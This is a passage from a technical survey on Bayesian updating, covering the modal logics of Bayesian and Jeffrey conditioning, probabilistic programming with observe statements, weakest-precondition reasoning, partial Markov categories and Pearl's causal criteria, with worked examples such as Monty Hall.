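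A computable list of axioms would provide such an algorithm. We could test a formula by searching for a derivation and, at the same time, for a finite frame in which the formula fails. One of the searches would eventually succeed.

Both proofs concern the intuitionistic logic. A standard translation, which inserts □ at fixed places in a formula, extends the result to the modal version and so to Bayesian learning.

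### Infinitely many possibilities

Two of the four laws depend on how many possibilities there are. Suppose the possibilities are the numbers 1, 2, 3, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and let φ mean that the agent has excluded a finite, even number of them. φ is true at the start, when the agent has excluded none. Excluding one number makes φ false, and excluding another makes it true again. The agent can keep excluding numbers forever, so Grzegorczyk's axiom fails.

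McKinsey's axiom holds here because the agent can learn which number it is. It fails for a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, where every point has probability 0, so conditioning never makes the agent certain of the number. Let φ mean that the region the agent has not ruled out has a length above 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ and at most 1/2ⁿ for some even n. Whatever the agent has learned, further evidence can make φ true, and more evidence after that can make it false. So □◇φ is true and ◇□φ is false.

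Gyenis (2018), in *Standard Bayes logic is not finitely axiomatizable*, extends the negative result to standard Borel spaces, which include all finite and countable sets and the real line. No list of axioms with finitely many letters is enough for these spaces either. The copying argument uses single outcomes, which may have probability 0, so Gyenis treats them as limits of shrinking regions and gives each the label of its limit. This step has a gap in the 2018 preprint because the label can depend on the regions chosen. For example, the point 0.3 is the limit both of regions that add a shrinking interval next to 0 and of regions that add one next to 1/2, and the two kinds of region may have different labels.

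We can avoid limits by using regions of non-zero probability in place of single pipes. We shrink the regions until no further shrinking changes the label of any combination of them. This process must end, because shrinking only moves labels forward through a finite lantern. The regions then behave like single outcomes, and the limits on copying are the same as before.

This argument does not require a standard Borel space, so it also applies to the logic of all probability spaces. It shows that this logic is stronger than S4 and has no finite list of axioms, which settles two questions that Gyenis left open.

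### Jeffrey logics

Gyenis (2018), in *Finite Jeffrey logic is not finitely axiomatizable*, replaces Bayesian conditioning with Jeffrey's rule. A distribution q is then accessible from a distribution p if applying the rule to p, with some partition and some new probabilities for its cells, gives q.

With finitely many possibilities, each possibility can be its own cell. The agent can then reach every distribution that gives probability 0 to whatever already has probability 0, a relation known as absolute continuity. From the prior for the pipes, the agent can move to 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and back. Each of the seven states in the table becomes a group of distributions that give nonzero probability to the same pipes, and the agent can move between any two distributions in a group. The groups for the three states of certainty each contain only one distribution.

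The first three laws still hold. A distribution is accessible from itself, zeros remain zeros over any number of steps, and the agent can still become certain of one pipe. But Grzegorczyk's axiom fails even for two pipes. Let φ mean "left has probability 1/2". Wherever φ is true, at least two pipes are open, so one glimpse can raise the probability to 0.6 and another can bring it back to 1/2.

If a formula fails in a Medvedev frame, we can make it fail in the corresponding Jeffrey frame by letting the truth of each letter depend only on which outcomes have positive probability. So every law of the finite Jeffrey logic is a law of the finite Bayes logic, but not the other way round.

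Gyenis proves that the finite Jeffrey logic has no finite list of axioms either. The proof again uses lanterns. No two points of a lantern are accessible from each other, so distributions that are accessible from each other must have the same label. The labels then depend only on which pipes are open, and the earlier proof applies. The argument also covers countably infinite sets if partitions may have infinitely many cells. The finite Jeffrey logic has no computable list of axioms, because the translation from Medvedev's logic puts □ before every letter, and a formula that begins with □ has the same truth value throughout a group.

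Bayesian updates with soft predicates would give the same frames. For instance, the predicate with the values 2/15, 3/10 and 1 also takes the prior for the pipes to 0.2, 0.3, 0.5. Pearl's rule therefore has the same modal logic as Jeffrey's if any channel is allowed. □ and ◇ express only which distributions can be reached by updating on some piece of evidence, and these are the same for both rules, even though the rules can give different results for the same evidence.

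### Why the completeness theorems still stand

These results are compatible with the dynamic logics whose reduction axioms give them complete proof systems, because the languages differ in what they can express. Among those dynamic logics, Kooi's logic of announcements is also decidable.

The modal language has no numbers, so it can't express the product rule or any other connection between prior and posterior probabilities. It also doesn't name the evidence. A reduction axiom works for [not middle] because that operator specifies which possibilities to remove, whereas □ covers all possible evidence at once. For the three pipes, we could replace □ψ with the conjunction of [E]ψ for the seven events E of non-zero probability, and then remove the operators in the usual way. But four pipes would require fifteen events and five pipes thirty-one, so no single formula of this kind works for every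 finite number of pipes.

The letters also differ from those of dynamic epistemic logic, which stand for facts about the world that learning doesn't change. Here they stand for arbitrary properties of distributions, and a law has to hold for all of them. Almeida and Knudstorp describe a similar contrast in inquisitive logic, which covers questions as well as statements. Its letters stand for statements, and a computer can decide whether a formula is valid by checking finitely many sets of possibilities. But some valid formulas become invalid if we replace a letter with a question. For example, "not not p" implies p if p is a statement, but not if p is the question whether it is raining. The formulas that remain valid under every replacement are exactly those of Medvedev's logic, which is undecidable.

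Gyenis takes the negative results to indicate that axiomatic approaches to belief revision might be severely limited. This seems too broad, since Medvedev frames describe any agent who learns by ruling out possibilities, with or without probabilities. But the results do limit how much Jacobs's calculus could express. If it covered every finite number of possibilities and had variables for arbitrary properties of distributions and an operator for "whatever the agent learns", it would contain the finite Bayes logic, and no computable set of derivation rules could be both sound and complete. The composition law and the product rule don't need such variables or such an operator, because they describe the effect of evidence named in the formula.

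## Languages with an observe statement and their equations

A probabilistic program makes random choices, records observations with observe statements, and returns a value whose distribution is the posterior. Laws of updating then become equations between programs, and we can replace a program with an equal one inside a larger program.

Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, present a small language of this kind for solving puzzles by hand. It has three kinds of statement:

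- x ← f(y) draws a value for x from the channel f with input y. If there is no input, f is a distribution.
- OBSERVE(x = y) keeps only the cases in which x and y have the same value.
- RETURN(x) ends the program with x as its result.

To work through a program, we keep a list of the possible combinations of values and their probabilities. Sampling splits the items. OBSERVE crosses out the items that don't fit the evidence and leaves the others unchanged, so the probabilities may add up to less than 1 and the list is called a subdistribution. At the end we divide each probability by the remaining total, which is the validity of all the evidence.

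### Monty Hall and the host who slips

In the Monty Hall puzzle, suppose the contestant has chosen the middle door and the host opens the left one. The program has four lines:

| Statement | Subdistribution afterwards |
|---|---|
| car ← uniform(left, middle, right) | left 1/3, middle 1/3, right 1/3 |
| host ← a door that is neither the middle one nor the car's | car left, host right 1/3; car middle, host left 1/6; car middle, host right 1/6; car right, host left 1/3 |
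| OBSERVE(host = left) | car middle, host left 1/6; car right, host left 1/3 |
| RETURN(car) | middle 1/6, right 1/3 |

The validity is 1/2, so the posterior is 1/3 for the middle door and 2/3 for the right one, as in the event model.

In a variant by Jeffrey Rosenthal, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally pushes open the left door, which has no car behind it. The program becomes:

| Statement | Subdistribution afterwards |
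|---|---|
| car ← uniform(left, middle, right) | left 1/3, middle 1/3, right 1/3 |
| OBSERVE(car ≠ left) | middle 1/3, right 1/3 |
| RETURN(car) | middle 1/3, right 1/3 |

The validity is now 2/3 and each remaining door has probability 1/2, so switching makes no difference.

This program leaves out the slip. We could add a line that makes the host fall against the left or the right door with equal probability, and then observe both that it was the left door and that the car isn't there. The middle and right doors would each have weight 1/6 before normalization, so the validity would drop to 1/3, but the posterior would be the same.

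The notation can also show that two puzzles are the same. In the three prisoners problem, a governor pardons one of A, B and C at random. The warden may not tell A whether he was pardoned, but names another prisoner who will be executed. If we rename the middle, left and right doors A, B and C, the Monty Hall program becomes the program for this problem. After the warden names B, the probability that A was pardoned is still 1/3, and the probability that C was pardoned is 2/3.

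Di Lavore and colleagues argue more broadly that proper formalisation dispels confusion. It does so for the arithmetic, but someone still has to choose the program. In another of their puzzles, a sailor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If there is one, chance decides whether it is born in port A or port B, and if there are two, one is born in each. You are a child of his, born in port A. If the program includes a line observing that there is a child in port A, the probability that you are the only child is 1/3. Without that line, it is 1/2. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence counts as evidence in such cases, and the notation does not settle whether the program should include the line.

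### The rules and a derivation

The language has four rules for rewriting programs:

- Interchange: two neighbouring statements can swap places if neither uses a variable that the other introduces.
- Commutativity: OBSERVE(x = y) is the same as OBSERVE(y = x).
- Frobenius rule: after OBSERVE(x = y), we can replace x by y in the rest of the program.
- Idempotency: we can delete OBSERVE(x = x).

With interchange, we can choose the door the host falls against before or after placing the car. In the original puzzle we can't, because the host's choice depends on where the car is.

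We can also derive that observing the same equality twice adds nothing. Start with

OBSERVE(x = y); OBSERVE(y = x); RETURN(x)

The Frobenius rule replaces x by y after the first statement, which gives

OBSERVE(x = y); OBSERVE(y = y); RETURN(y)

Idempotency then deletes the middle statement. This corresponds to the equation E & E = E for sharp predicates.

To delete a repeated OBSERVE(host = left), the same derivation needs the further premise that "left" always gives the same value. The statement is short for "h ← left; OBSERVE(host = h)", and the rules treat "left" as a symbol for any distribution, even a random one. If it stood for "left with probability 3/4, otherwise right", one observation would multiply the probabilities of host = left and host = right by 3/4 and 1/4, and two observations would multiply them by 9/16 and 1/16.

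### What the completeness theorem covers

Di Lavore and colleagues prove that the rules are sound and complete for copy-discard-compare categories. Such a category consists of processes with inputs and outputs, which we can run one after another or side by side. For every type of value, it includes a process that copies a value, one that discards it, and one that compares two values and passes on their common value if they are equal. A few laws relate these processes. For example, copying a value and discarding one of the copies changes nothing, and neither does copying a value and comparing the copies.

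Channels that produce subdistributions form such a category, in which the comparison fails if the two values differ. Relations also form one, but they specify only which outputs are possible for each input, not how probable they are. An equation is derivable only if it holds in every such category, whatever processes its symbols stand for.

The theorem therefore covers how information flows through a program, but not the probabilities. We can't derive the answer of 2/3 in the Monty Hall puzzle from the rules, because "uniform" is just a name in them. We calculated it with subdistributions instead. Di Lavore and colleagues explain that completeness for subdistributions would require the laws of convex sums, which are weighted averages with weights that add up to 1. They chose not to add these laws because doing so would exclude many other models, including continuous probability.

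Normalisation needs no symbol of its own, since Di Lavore and colleagues define it by two equations between programs. They prove that normalising after each line gives the same final result as normalising once at the end, provided that each normalisation covers the list of all cases so far. Normalising later lines separately for each earlier value would wrongly give 1/2 for each door in the Monty Hall puzzle.

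### A complete system that includes the numbers

*A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (Piedeleu, Torres-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) gives axioms for deriving posterior probabilities. It translates programs without loops into circuits whose wires carry the values true and false. The circuits have the usual gates for "and" and "not", and can copy and discard values. One component, flip p, outputs true with probability p, and another compares two wires. Circuits can represent any finite set by using one wire for each possibility.

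Some of the axioms for circuits without comparisons are those of Boolean algebra and the laws of copying and discarding. Others concern probabilities, such as the axiom that negating flip p gives flip 1 − p. Another axiom expresses Bayes' theorem as a rule for redrawing circuits. It lets us describe two variables in either order, by giving the probability of the first and then that of the second given the first, or the other way round.

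The main axiom for conditioning removes a comparison. If we compare two independent flips with probabilities p and q, the result is a single flip with probability

r = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

provided the denominator is not zero. This is the Bayesian update of flip p with a predicate that has the value q at true and 1 − q at false. The axiom itself also covers flips that depend on each other. A separate axiom covers contradictions and makes all circuits with an impossible comparison equal.

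An example by Piedeleu and colleagues concerns an urn with one ball, which is red or blue with equal probability. Someone adds a red ball, then draws one of the two at random, and it is red. In outline, we can derive the probability that the original ball was red as follows:

1. The drawn ball is red with probability 1 if the original ball is red, and 1/2 if it is blue.
2. We change the order of the variables. The drawn ball is red with probability 3/4. The original ball is then red with probability 2/3 if the drawn ball is red, and 0 if it is blue.
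3. The conditioning axiom replaces "a flip with probability 3/4 that must come out true" by "true".
4. What remains is flip 2/3.

The axioms also imply that John von Neumann's method gets a fair result from a biased coin for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The method is to toss the coin twice, start again if the two results are the same, and otherwise keep the first. This amounts to comparing the first toss with the negation of the second, or flip p with flip 1 − p, so the formula for r gives p(1 − p) / (2p(1 − p)) = 1/2.

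The completeness proof removes the comparisons one by one, then brings the remaining circuit into a standard form from which one can read the probabilities. Two circuits with the same meaning have the same standard form, so they are provably equal. But the numbers are only labels on the flips, so each axiom stands for infinitely many equations, one for each choice of numbers, and the arithmetic takes place outside the circuits.

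### Equality up to a factor

Comparing a wire with a fair coin halves every probability in the wire's subdistribution, because the comparison succeeds only half the time, but leaves the normalised distribution unchanged. Piedeleu and colleagues count circuits as equal if their subdistributions differ only by a constant factor, since normalisation removes it. The two programs for the host who slips, with validities of 2/3 and 1/3, are equal in this sense.

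The factor must be the same for every value of a program's inputs. Suppose one program takes an input x, observes that "x or a fair coin flip" is true, and returns "true". Another just returns "true". Normalising makes the two programs the same for each value of x. But if x is true with probability 0.1, the first program raises this to 0.1/0.55, or about 18%, because the observation always succeeds if x is true and only half the time if x is false. The second program leaves it at 10%.

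This notion of equality does not depend on the validity of the evidence. The product rule contains that validity, so it has no direct counterpart as an equation between circuits. The increase law would also require an inequality.

*Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions* (Stein and Staton, 2023) shows that ignoring the factor is safe only if a program can't choose whether to make an observation. Suppose a program flips a fair coin. On heads, it runs another program with validity Z and returns "true", and on tails it returns "false". After normalisation, "true" has probability Z/(Z + 1). This is 2/5 for one version of the slipping host and 1/4 for the other, so the versions are no longer interchangeable. This problem doesn't arise for the circuits, because a choice between two circuits contains both, and all their comparisons apply whichever one it selects.

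Stein and Staton show that when programs can make observations in only some branches, two programs are interchangeable if and only if their subdistributions are equal, including any constant factor. Piedeleu and colleagues expect that a few simple changes to their axioms would cover this stricter equality.

### Exact conditions and scores

Programming languages treat evidence in two ways. With exact conditioning, the programmer states that two quantities are equal, as in the languages above. With scoring, the program multiplies the weight of the current run by a number that measures how well the run fits the evidence. For finite distributions, an exact condition is the same as a score of 1 if the two quantities are equal and 0 if they are not.

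The two approaches differ for continuous quantities, where each individual value has probability 0. Suppose a program draws x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evidence is x = 40. With exact conditioning, the result is 40. If the program instead scores each run by testing whether x equals 40, practically every run gets weight 0, leaving no weight to normalise.

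Languages based on scoring use probability densities, which measure probability per unit of length. In an example by Stein and Staton, a quantity has a normal prior with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and a measurement with standard deviation 5 gives 40. With scoring, the program weights each run by the density of measuring 40 given that run's value, and the posterior has mean 42 and standard deviation 4.47. With exact conditioning, the program generates the measurement and then requires it to equal 40. This gives the same posterior but keeps the model separate from the data.

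Stein and Staton prove that exact conditioning obeys the interchange law and a substitution law like the Frobenius rule, including for normal distributions. They also prove an initialisation law: if a program draws a fresh variable and conditions it on a possible value, we can set the variable to that value instead. They use these laws to transform a random walk with exact observations into an equivalent program that uses only scores, which ordinary software can run.

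However, one can't always replace an equation in a condition by an equivalent one. Let x and y be independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The equations x − y = 0 and x/y = 1 have the same solutions, except when y = 0. Yet x lies within 0.1 of zero with probability 11% after conditioning on the first equation, and 1% after conditioning on the second. This is because "x − y is almost 0" allows the same difference between x and y everywhere, while "x/y is almost 1" allows a larger difference when the values are large. This is a form of Borel's paradox. Stein and Staton therefore take conditioning a variable on a particular value as basic, so a program has to specify whether it observes the difference or the ratio.

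### The objection to densities

In *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, Saad (2026) argues that scoring with densities is not always conditioning. Some programs have no posterior. For example, if x has the same normal distribution as before and each run gets the score exp(x²), the total weight is infinite and cannot be normalised.

In other cases the program returns a wrong result. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a number comes from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 or from another fair coin with the values 0 and 1, and we observe that the number is exactly 1. The score is a density of 1 in the first case and a probability of 1/2 in the second. The program compares the density with the probability as if they were the same kind of quantity, so it gives the second case a posterior of (1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 1/3. The correct posterior is 1, because a number from the uniform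 distribution is exactly 1 with probability 0.

Densities can also be incomparable. In another of Saad's examples, one branch observes two uniform numbers between 0 and 1 and the other observes only one. All the densities are 1, so each branch gets a posterior of 1/2. But if the numbers are lengths and we switch from metres to centimetres, each density becomes 1/100. The branch with one observation then gets 100/101, or about 99%, although only the unit has changed.

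One proposed remedy is to replace an exact value with a small interval around it and let the interval shrink. Saad shows that such limits can't give a probability distribution over all events. The exact evidence E has probability 0 given each interval, so its limiting probability is 0. But each interval has limiting probability 1, and E is the intersection of the intervals, so a probability distribution would have to give E probability 1.

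Saad instead defines conditioning by a general form of the averaging law. The evidence must be a quantity Z that the program names, and the posteriors for its values must average to the prior. For instance, if Z is the square of x, the posterior after observing 4 gives 2 and −2 a probability of 1/2 each. The averaging law determines the posteriors only up to a set of Z values with probability 0, so it does not determine the posterior for a single value like 4 when that value has probability 0. Stein and Staton can condition on a single value because they consider only particular families of distributions, such as normal ones, and allow only posteriors that vary with the evidence in the way typical of the family.

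None of this directly affects Jacobs's goal, since his updates apply to finite distributions and are undefined when the evidence has validity zero. But a calculus that also covered continuous quantities could not treat evidence simply as a set of possibilities.

### Calculating backwards through a program

Another way to reason about programs is to work backwards from a property of the result. The weakest precondition of a program is the least demanding condition on the initial state that guarantees a given condition afterwards. For example, to have x > 3 after adding 1 to x, we need x > 2 before.

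For probabilistic programs, we replace conditions with numbers. Given a quantity F that depends on the final state, we calculate its expected value as a function of the initial state. A sampling statement averages F over the possible outcomes. For an OBSERVE statement with a known outcome, we multiply F by 1 if the state fits the evidence and by 0 otherwise. Finally, we divide by the result of the same calculation with F = 1 for every final state.

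To find the probability of the right door in the Monty Hall puzzle, let F be 1 if the car is there and 0 otherwise:

1. OBSERVE(host = left) turns F into a quantity that is 1 if the car is on the right and the host opens the left door, and 0 otherwise.
2. Averaging over the host's choice gives 1 if the car is on the right, because the host then has to open the left door, and 0 otherwise.
3. Averaging over the position of the car gives 1/3.

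Starting with F = 1, the same steps give 1/2, the validity of the evidence. The posterior is therefore (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

Gürtler and Kaminski (2025), in *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments*, extend this method to programs that keep track of a belief state, a distribution over the possible states of something they can't observe directly. Their programs can make decisions based on the probabilities in the belief state. Their observe statement names a variable x but not its value, so one has to consider every possible outcome. If β is the belief state before the observation, the expected value of F afterwards is

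the sum over all values c of (β ⊨ x = c) · F(β|x = c)

where β|x = c is the Bayesian update of β with "x = c", and values with probability 0 contribute nothing.

In one example, a patient has a disease with probability 90%. Each round of treatment cures it with probability 25% and is followed by a test that is right 95% of the time. The program discharges the patient once the probability of disease is at most a threshold q. After the first treatment, the probability of disease is 67.5%. The test is then negative with probability 34.25%, which lowers the probability of disease to about 9.9%, and positive with probability 65.75%, which raises it to about 97.5%. Suppose q = 10%, and F is 1 if the belief state permits discharge and 0 otherwise. The rule gives 0.3425 · 1 + 0.6575 · 0 = 0.3425, so the patient can leave after one round with probability 34.25%.

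If F is the probability of disease, the averaging law makes the result 67.5% again. Gürtler and Kaminski's rule for simplifying the expected value of a quantity after an observation is the product rule. They prove that the whole calculus is sound, so a backwards calculation always gives the correct expected value.

The calculus also covers loops without a fixed number of rounds, which the circuits of Piedeleu and colleagues exclude. Exact values for loops are not computable in general, but one can prove upper bounds with an invariant, a quantity whose expected value never rises from one round to the next. In the patient example, let the invariant be q during treatment and the current probability of disease once the patient is discharged. Another round of treatment leaves it at q, and discharge cannot raise it because the program discharges a patient only when the probability of disease is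 at most q. The invariant starts at q, so the probability that the program ever discharges a patient who is still sick is at most q, whatever the test results and however many rounds it takes.

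## Pearl's and Jeffrey's rules in one calculus

A program with observe statements normalises once, after processing all the evidence. This suits Pearl's rule, which updates once. Jeffrey's rule updates separately for each possible outcome, so a calculus for both rules also needs a way to normalise part of a program.

### Diagrams with conditionals

*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) introduced a calculus of string diagrams that can express both Pearl's rule and Jeffrey's rule. *Partial Markov Categories* contains a longer, slightly revised account. In these diagrams, a box stands for a process, and a wire carries a value from one process to the next. A distribution is a box with only an output wire, a predicate is a box with only an input wire, and a channel has both. Other boxes copy, discard and compare values, as in the observe language.

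A process is deterministic if running it and copying the result is the same as copying its input and running it on each copy. It is total if running it and discarding the result is the same as discarding its input.

| Process | Deterministic | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 1 to a number | Yes | Yes |
| Tossing a coin | No | Yes |
| Checking that a value is "positive", and failing otherwise | Yes | No |
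| Tossing a coin, then failing on tails half the time | No | No |

Evidence makes a process non-total. We can't delete an observation just because nobody uses its result, since it has already ruled out some cases.

The most important law for comparison is the Frobenius law. Comparing x with y and then copying their common value gives the same result as copying y, comparing one copy with x and keeping the other.

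So far this matches the copy-discard-compare categories of the observe language. The new axiom concerns conditionals. It lets us split any process with two outputs into one that produces the first output and another that produces the second output from the first and the original input. In the unclear-test example, the pair of health and test result splits into the predicted results (7/12 positive and 5/12 negative) and a channel from results to health. This channel gives illness a probability of 3/7 after a positive result and 1/5 after a negative one. The channel is the Bayesian inversion of the test c, written c†. It depends on the prior, and the axiom does not determine it for outcomes of probability zero.

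Normalisation follows from the same axiom. We split a process into its probability of success and a normalised process that produces the output given success. Their product is the original process, so this factorisation is another form of the product rule.

### The two updates and their agreement

Let ω be the prior and c the channel. Jeffrey's rule takes a distribution ρ over outcomes as evidence and feeds it into c†. Pearl's rule takes a predicate q on outcomes as evidence. To apply it, we draw a hidden state from ω and copy it, send one copy through c and then into q, and keep the other as the result.

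Pearl's diagram still needs normalising. For the unclear test, it gives 5/24 for "ill" and 8/24 for "healthy", which normalise to 5/13 and 8/13. *Partial Markov Categories* describes the diagram and its normalised version as equivalent definitions, but they differ by a factor of 13/24.

Now suppose the outcome is definitely y. Jeffrey's rule feeds y into c†. For Pearl's rule, the predicate q compares the outcome with y and discards the common value. The diagrams show as follows that the two updates agree:

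1. Pearl's diagram draws a hidden state, copies it and sends one copy through c. This produces a hidden state and an outcome.
2. By the definition of c†, we can produce the same pair in the other order. We draw the outcome from the predicted distribution π, copy it and send one copy through c† to get the hidden state.
3. The predicate compares the other copy of the outcome with y. By the Frobenius law, we can instead copy y, compare one of its copies with the outcome and send the other through c†.
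4. Because y is deterministic, copying it is the same as having two separate boxes for y. The diagram therefore falls into two unconnected parts. One compares the predicted outcome with y and has no output, so it is just a number, π(y). The other feeds y into c†.
5. Normalising removes the number and leaves Jeffrey's update.

For a clear positive, the number is 7/12, and the other part gives illness a probability of 3/7. The first four steps prove a general form of Bayes' theorem: the prior probability of x times the probability of y given x equals π(y) times the posterior probability of x given y. These steps use no arithmetic, so the theorem also holds for relations, which record only what is possible.

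If the result is uncertain, the first three steps still work, but the diagram doesn't split into separate parts, because copying one random value is different from drawing two independently. The outcome that enters c† has the distribution π|q, which is π updated with q. Pearl's rule is therefore Jeffrey's rule with π|q as the evidence. Jacobs proved this by calculation, and it explains the weights 21/26 and 5/26 in the unclear test.

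### One normalisation or several

Jeffrey's rule normalises for each outcome separately. The channel c† divides the cases with a positive result by 7/12 and those with a negative result by 5/12. Neither divisor depends on the evidence, so a clinic could calculate c† once and apply it to any evidence about the result, as long as the prior stays the same.

Pearl's rule can't work this way, because it normalises once for both results together, using a total that depends on the evidence. Suppose a report favours neither result. If each result has probability 1/2, a channel that gives 3/7 for a clear positive and 1/5 for a clear negative must give their average, 11/35, or about 31%. This is the answer from Jeffrey's rule. Under Pearl's rule, the report changes nothing, so the probability of illness stays at 1/3.

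Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025), in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, calculate such channels for larger networks. One example is a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures can cause a whole system to fail. The system fails with probability 1/8 if a certain intermediate fault has occurred, and otherwise it can't fail. If an engineer's final probability for the fault is 80%, Jeffrey's rule gives a probability of 0.8 · 1/8 = 10% that the system fails.

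### Composition that depends on the brackets

The system in *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* builds normalisation into composition. To run g after f, we multiply the probabilities along each path and add the products for each final value, as usual, but then divide each sum by the total of all the sums. If that total is zero, the result is failure.

Ordinary composition is associative, so running f and then the combination of g and h gives the same result as running the combination of f and g and then h. With normalisation at each step, the result can depend on how the steps are bracketed.

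Take the Monty Hall program in which the contestant has chosen the middle door and the host opens the left one. If we run it from the top, the right door gets probability 2/3. But suppose we put brackets around the host's choice and the observation, so that they form a separate program for each position of the car:

| Car behind | Prior | Probability that the host opens left | After normalising in the brackets | Posterior |
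|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 1/3 | 0 | Failure | 0 |
| Middle door | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Right door | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The paper interprets this as an intervention, in which someone forces the host to open the left door and the game stops if that is impossible. The host's choice then provides no information about the other two doors, and the answer is the same as for the host who slips on a banana peel.

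In general, the brackets discard how probable the evidence was in each state and keep only whether it was possible. If it was possible in every state, the prior doesn't change. An intervention should behave this way, since we learn nothing about the temperature by forcing a thermometer to show 40 degrees. The Monty Hall case fits less well, because if someone could open the left door wherever the car was, the car would still be behind it with probability 1/3. The case can therefore be read as an intervention only with the extra rule that stops the game.

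Brackets also separate Pearl's rule from Jeffrey's. The program for the unclear test has five lines:

1. report ← positive with probability 3/4, negative with probability 1/4
2. health ← prior
3. result ← test(health)
4. OBSERVE(result = report)
5. RETURN(health)

Without extra brackets, the program gives Pearl's answer, because it divides the probability of each remaining case by the same total, 13/24. With brackets around lines 2 to 4, it gives Jeffrey's answer, because the bracketed part normalises separately for each report, so the reports keep their probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. There are other ways to bracket the first four lines, but only these two perform a Bayesian update with lines 2 to 4.

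### Why associativity has to fail

A better definition of normalised composition would be associative. Suppose one machine picks a red ball with probability 2/3 and a blue ball with probability 1/3, then loses each red ball with probability 1/2. A second machine does the same with the colours swapped. Both machines deliver a red ball, a blue ball or nothing with equal probability, 1/3.

If we normalise at the end, red and blue each have probability 1/2 for both machines. If we normalise the second step separately for each colour, the losses disappear, and red has probability 2/3 for the first machine and 1/3 for the second. Associativity would require normalising inside a machine to give the same result as normalising its output. Since both machines have the same output, the two inner results would have to be equal, but they differ.

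The paper extends this argument from a loss of one half to any loss, and so proves a theorem about distributive laws, the standard way to combine two kinds of process, here chance and failure, so that composition stays associative. The only distributive law that turns subdistributions into either full distributions or failure is the one that turns any subdistribution with missing probability into failure. Under this law, the Monty Hall program has no answer. Ana Sokolova and Harald Woracek had proved an equivalent result in 2018.

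For three steps in a row, the brackets still make no difference in any of these cases:

- The first step involves no chance.
- The second step involves no chance.
- The third step can't fail.

The first two cases allow steps that may fail, as long as they give a single value when they succeed. Brackets can therefore matter only when two chance steps come before the evidence, as in Monty Hall, where the car's position and the host's choice are both random.

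Brackets also make no difference if we record only which outcomes are possible, not their probabilities. Pearl's and Jeffrey's rules then agree, provided every reported outcome was possible beforehand. Both keep the hidden states that could have produced at least one of the reported outcomes.

The renormalisation lemma is a general version of the rule from the observe language that lets us normalise after each line. In *Partial Markov Categories* it takes the form

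n(f; g) = n(n(f); g)

where n stands for normalisation and the semicolon for ordinary composition. As before, we may not also normalise g separately for each of its inputs.

Several rules from the observe language still hold in the calculus of brackets. We can swap independent lines, use the Frobenius law, and delete a chance step that can't fail if nothing uses its result. A further rule, disintegration, uses a conditional distribution written as a program in brackets. To draw y given x from a joint distribution, the program draws a new pair, observes that its first part equals x and returns its second part. By disintegration, drawing x from the joint distribution and then y from this program is the same as drawing the pair directly.

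### The back-door and front-door criteria

The paper uses these rules to derive two results from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. An intervention sets a variable X to a value from outside, without changing the causes of X. Pearl's criteria are conditions under which we can calculate its effect on another variable Y from observations alone. They apply to a graph with arrows from causes to effects. A back-door path from X to Y is a path that starts with an arrow into X, such as one through a common cause of both.

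A set of variables U satisfies the back-door criterion if X influences none of them and holding them fixed blocks every back-door path. We then have

P(Y = y after setting X to a) = the sum over u of P(U = u) · P(Y = y given X = a and U = u)

Suppose half of all patients are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. With the drug, 50% of severe cases and 90% of mild cases recover. Without it, 40% of severe cases and 80% of mild cases recover. Overall, 58% of patients who took the drug recover, compared with 72% of the others, because the drug goes mostly to severe cases. If severity is the only common cause, the formula gives a recovery rate of 70% with the drug and 60% without it.

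We can write this as a program that first draws a patient and keeps only the severity. Inside brackets, the program then draws a second patient, observes that this patient has the same severity and took the drug, and returns whether the second patient recovered. The resulting probability of recovery is 70%. Without the brackets, the same lines give 58%.

The calculation is also an instance of Jeffrey's rule. Conditioning on the drug raises the probability of a severe case from 50% to 80%. Jeffrey's rule, with severity as the partition, then sets it back to 50% and leaves the recovery rate for each level of severity unchanged.

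The front-door criterion can help if nobody has measured the common cause. It requires variables Z between X and Y that meet three conditions. All the influence of X on Y must go through Z, no back-door path from X to Z may be open, and holding X fixed must block every back-door path from Z to Y. The formula is

P(Y = y after setting X to a) = the sum over z of P(Z = z given X = a) · (the sum over x of P(X = x) · P(Y = y given X = x and Z = z))

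In a standard example, smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, while unknown genes may influence both smoking and cancer. Jacobs and colleagues work it out with illustrative data:

| Group | Share of people | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with tar | 22% | 10/11 |
| Smokers without tar | 15% | 1/3 |
| Non-smokers with tar | 3% | 2/3 |
| Non-smokers without tar | 60% | 1/6 |

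Averaged over the 37% who smoke and the 63% who don't, the probability of cancer is about 75.6% with tar and 22.8% without. Of the smokers, 22/37 have tar. Cancer would therefore occur in about 54.2% of people if everyone were made to smoke, and in 25.3% if everyone were kept from smoking. The observed rates are 67.6% for smokers and 19.0% for non-smokers, so if the assumed graph is right, part of the difference comes from the genes.

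In the calculus, we describe the data by a program that draws the genes, then smoking given the genes, tar given smoking, and cancer given tar and genes. We can derive the front-door formula as follows:

1. If we observe that someone smokes and return only the tar, we can delete the line for cancer. This leaves the channel from smoking to tar.
2. If we observe smoking and tar and return cancer, the program becomes one that draws the genes given smoking, then cancer given tar and those genes. Tar provides no further information about the genes once we know about smoking.
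3. The formula combines these parts. It draws tar for someone we have made smoke, then draws smoking from the whole population, the genes given this smoking, and cancer given tar and genes.
4. By disintegration, drawing smoking and then the genes given smoking is the same as drawing the genes directly. What remains is the program for the intervention.

The derivation requires every combination of smoking and tar to have non-zero probability. The two proofs cover only these arrangements of variables, whereas Pearl's criteria apply to graphs of any size.

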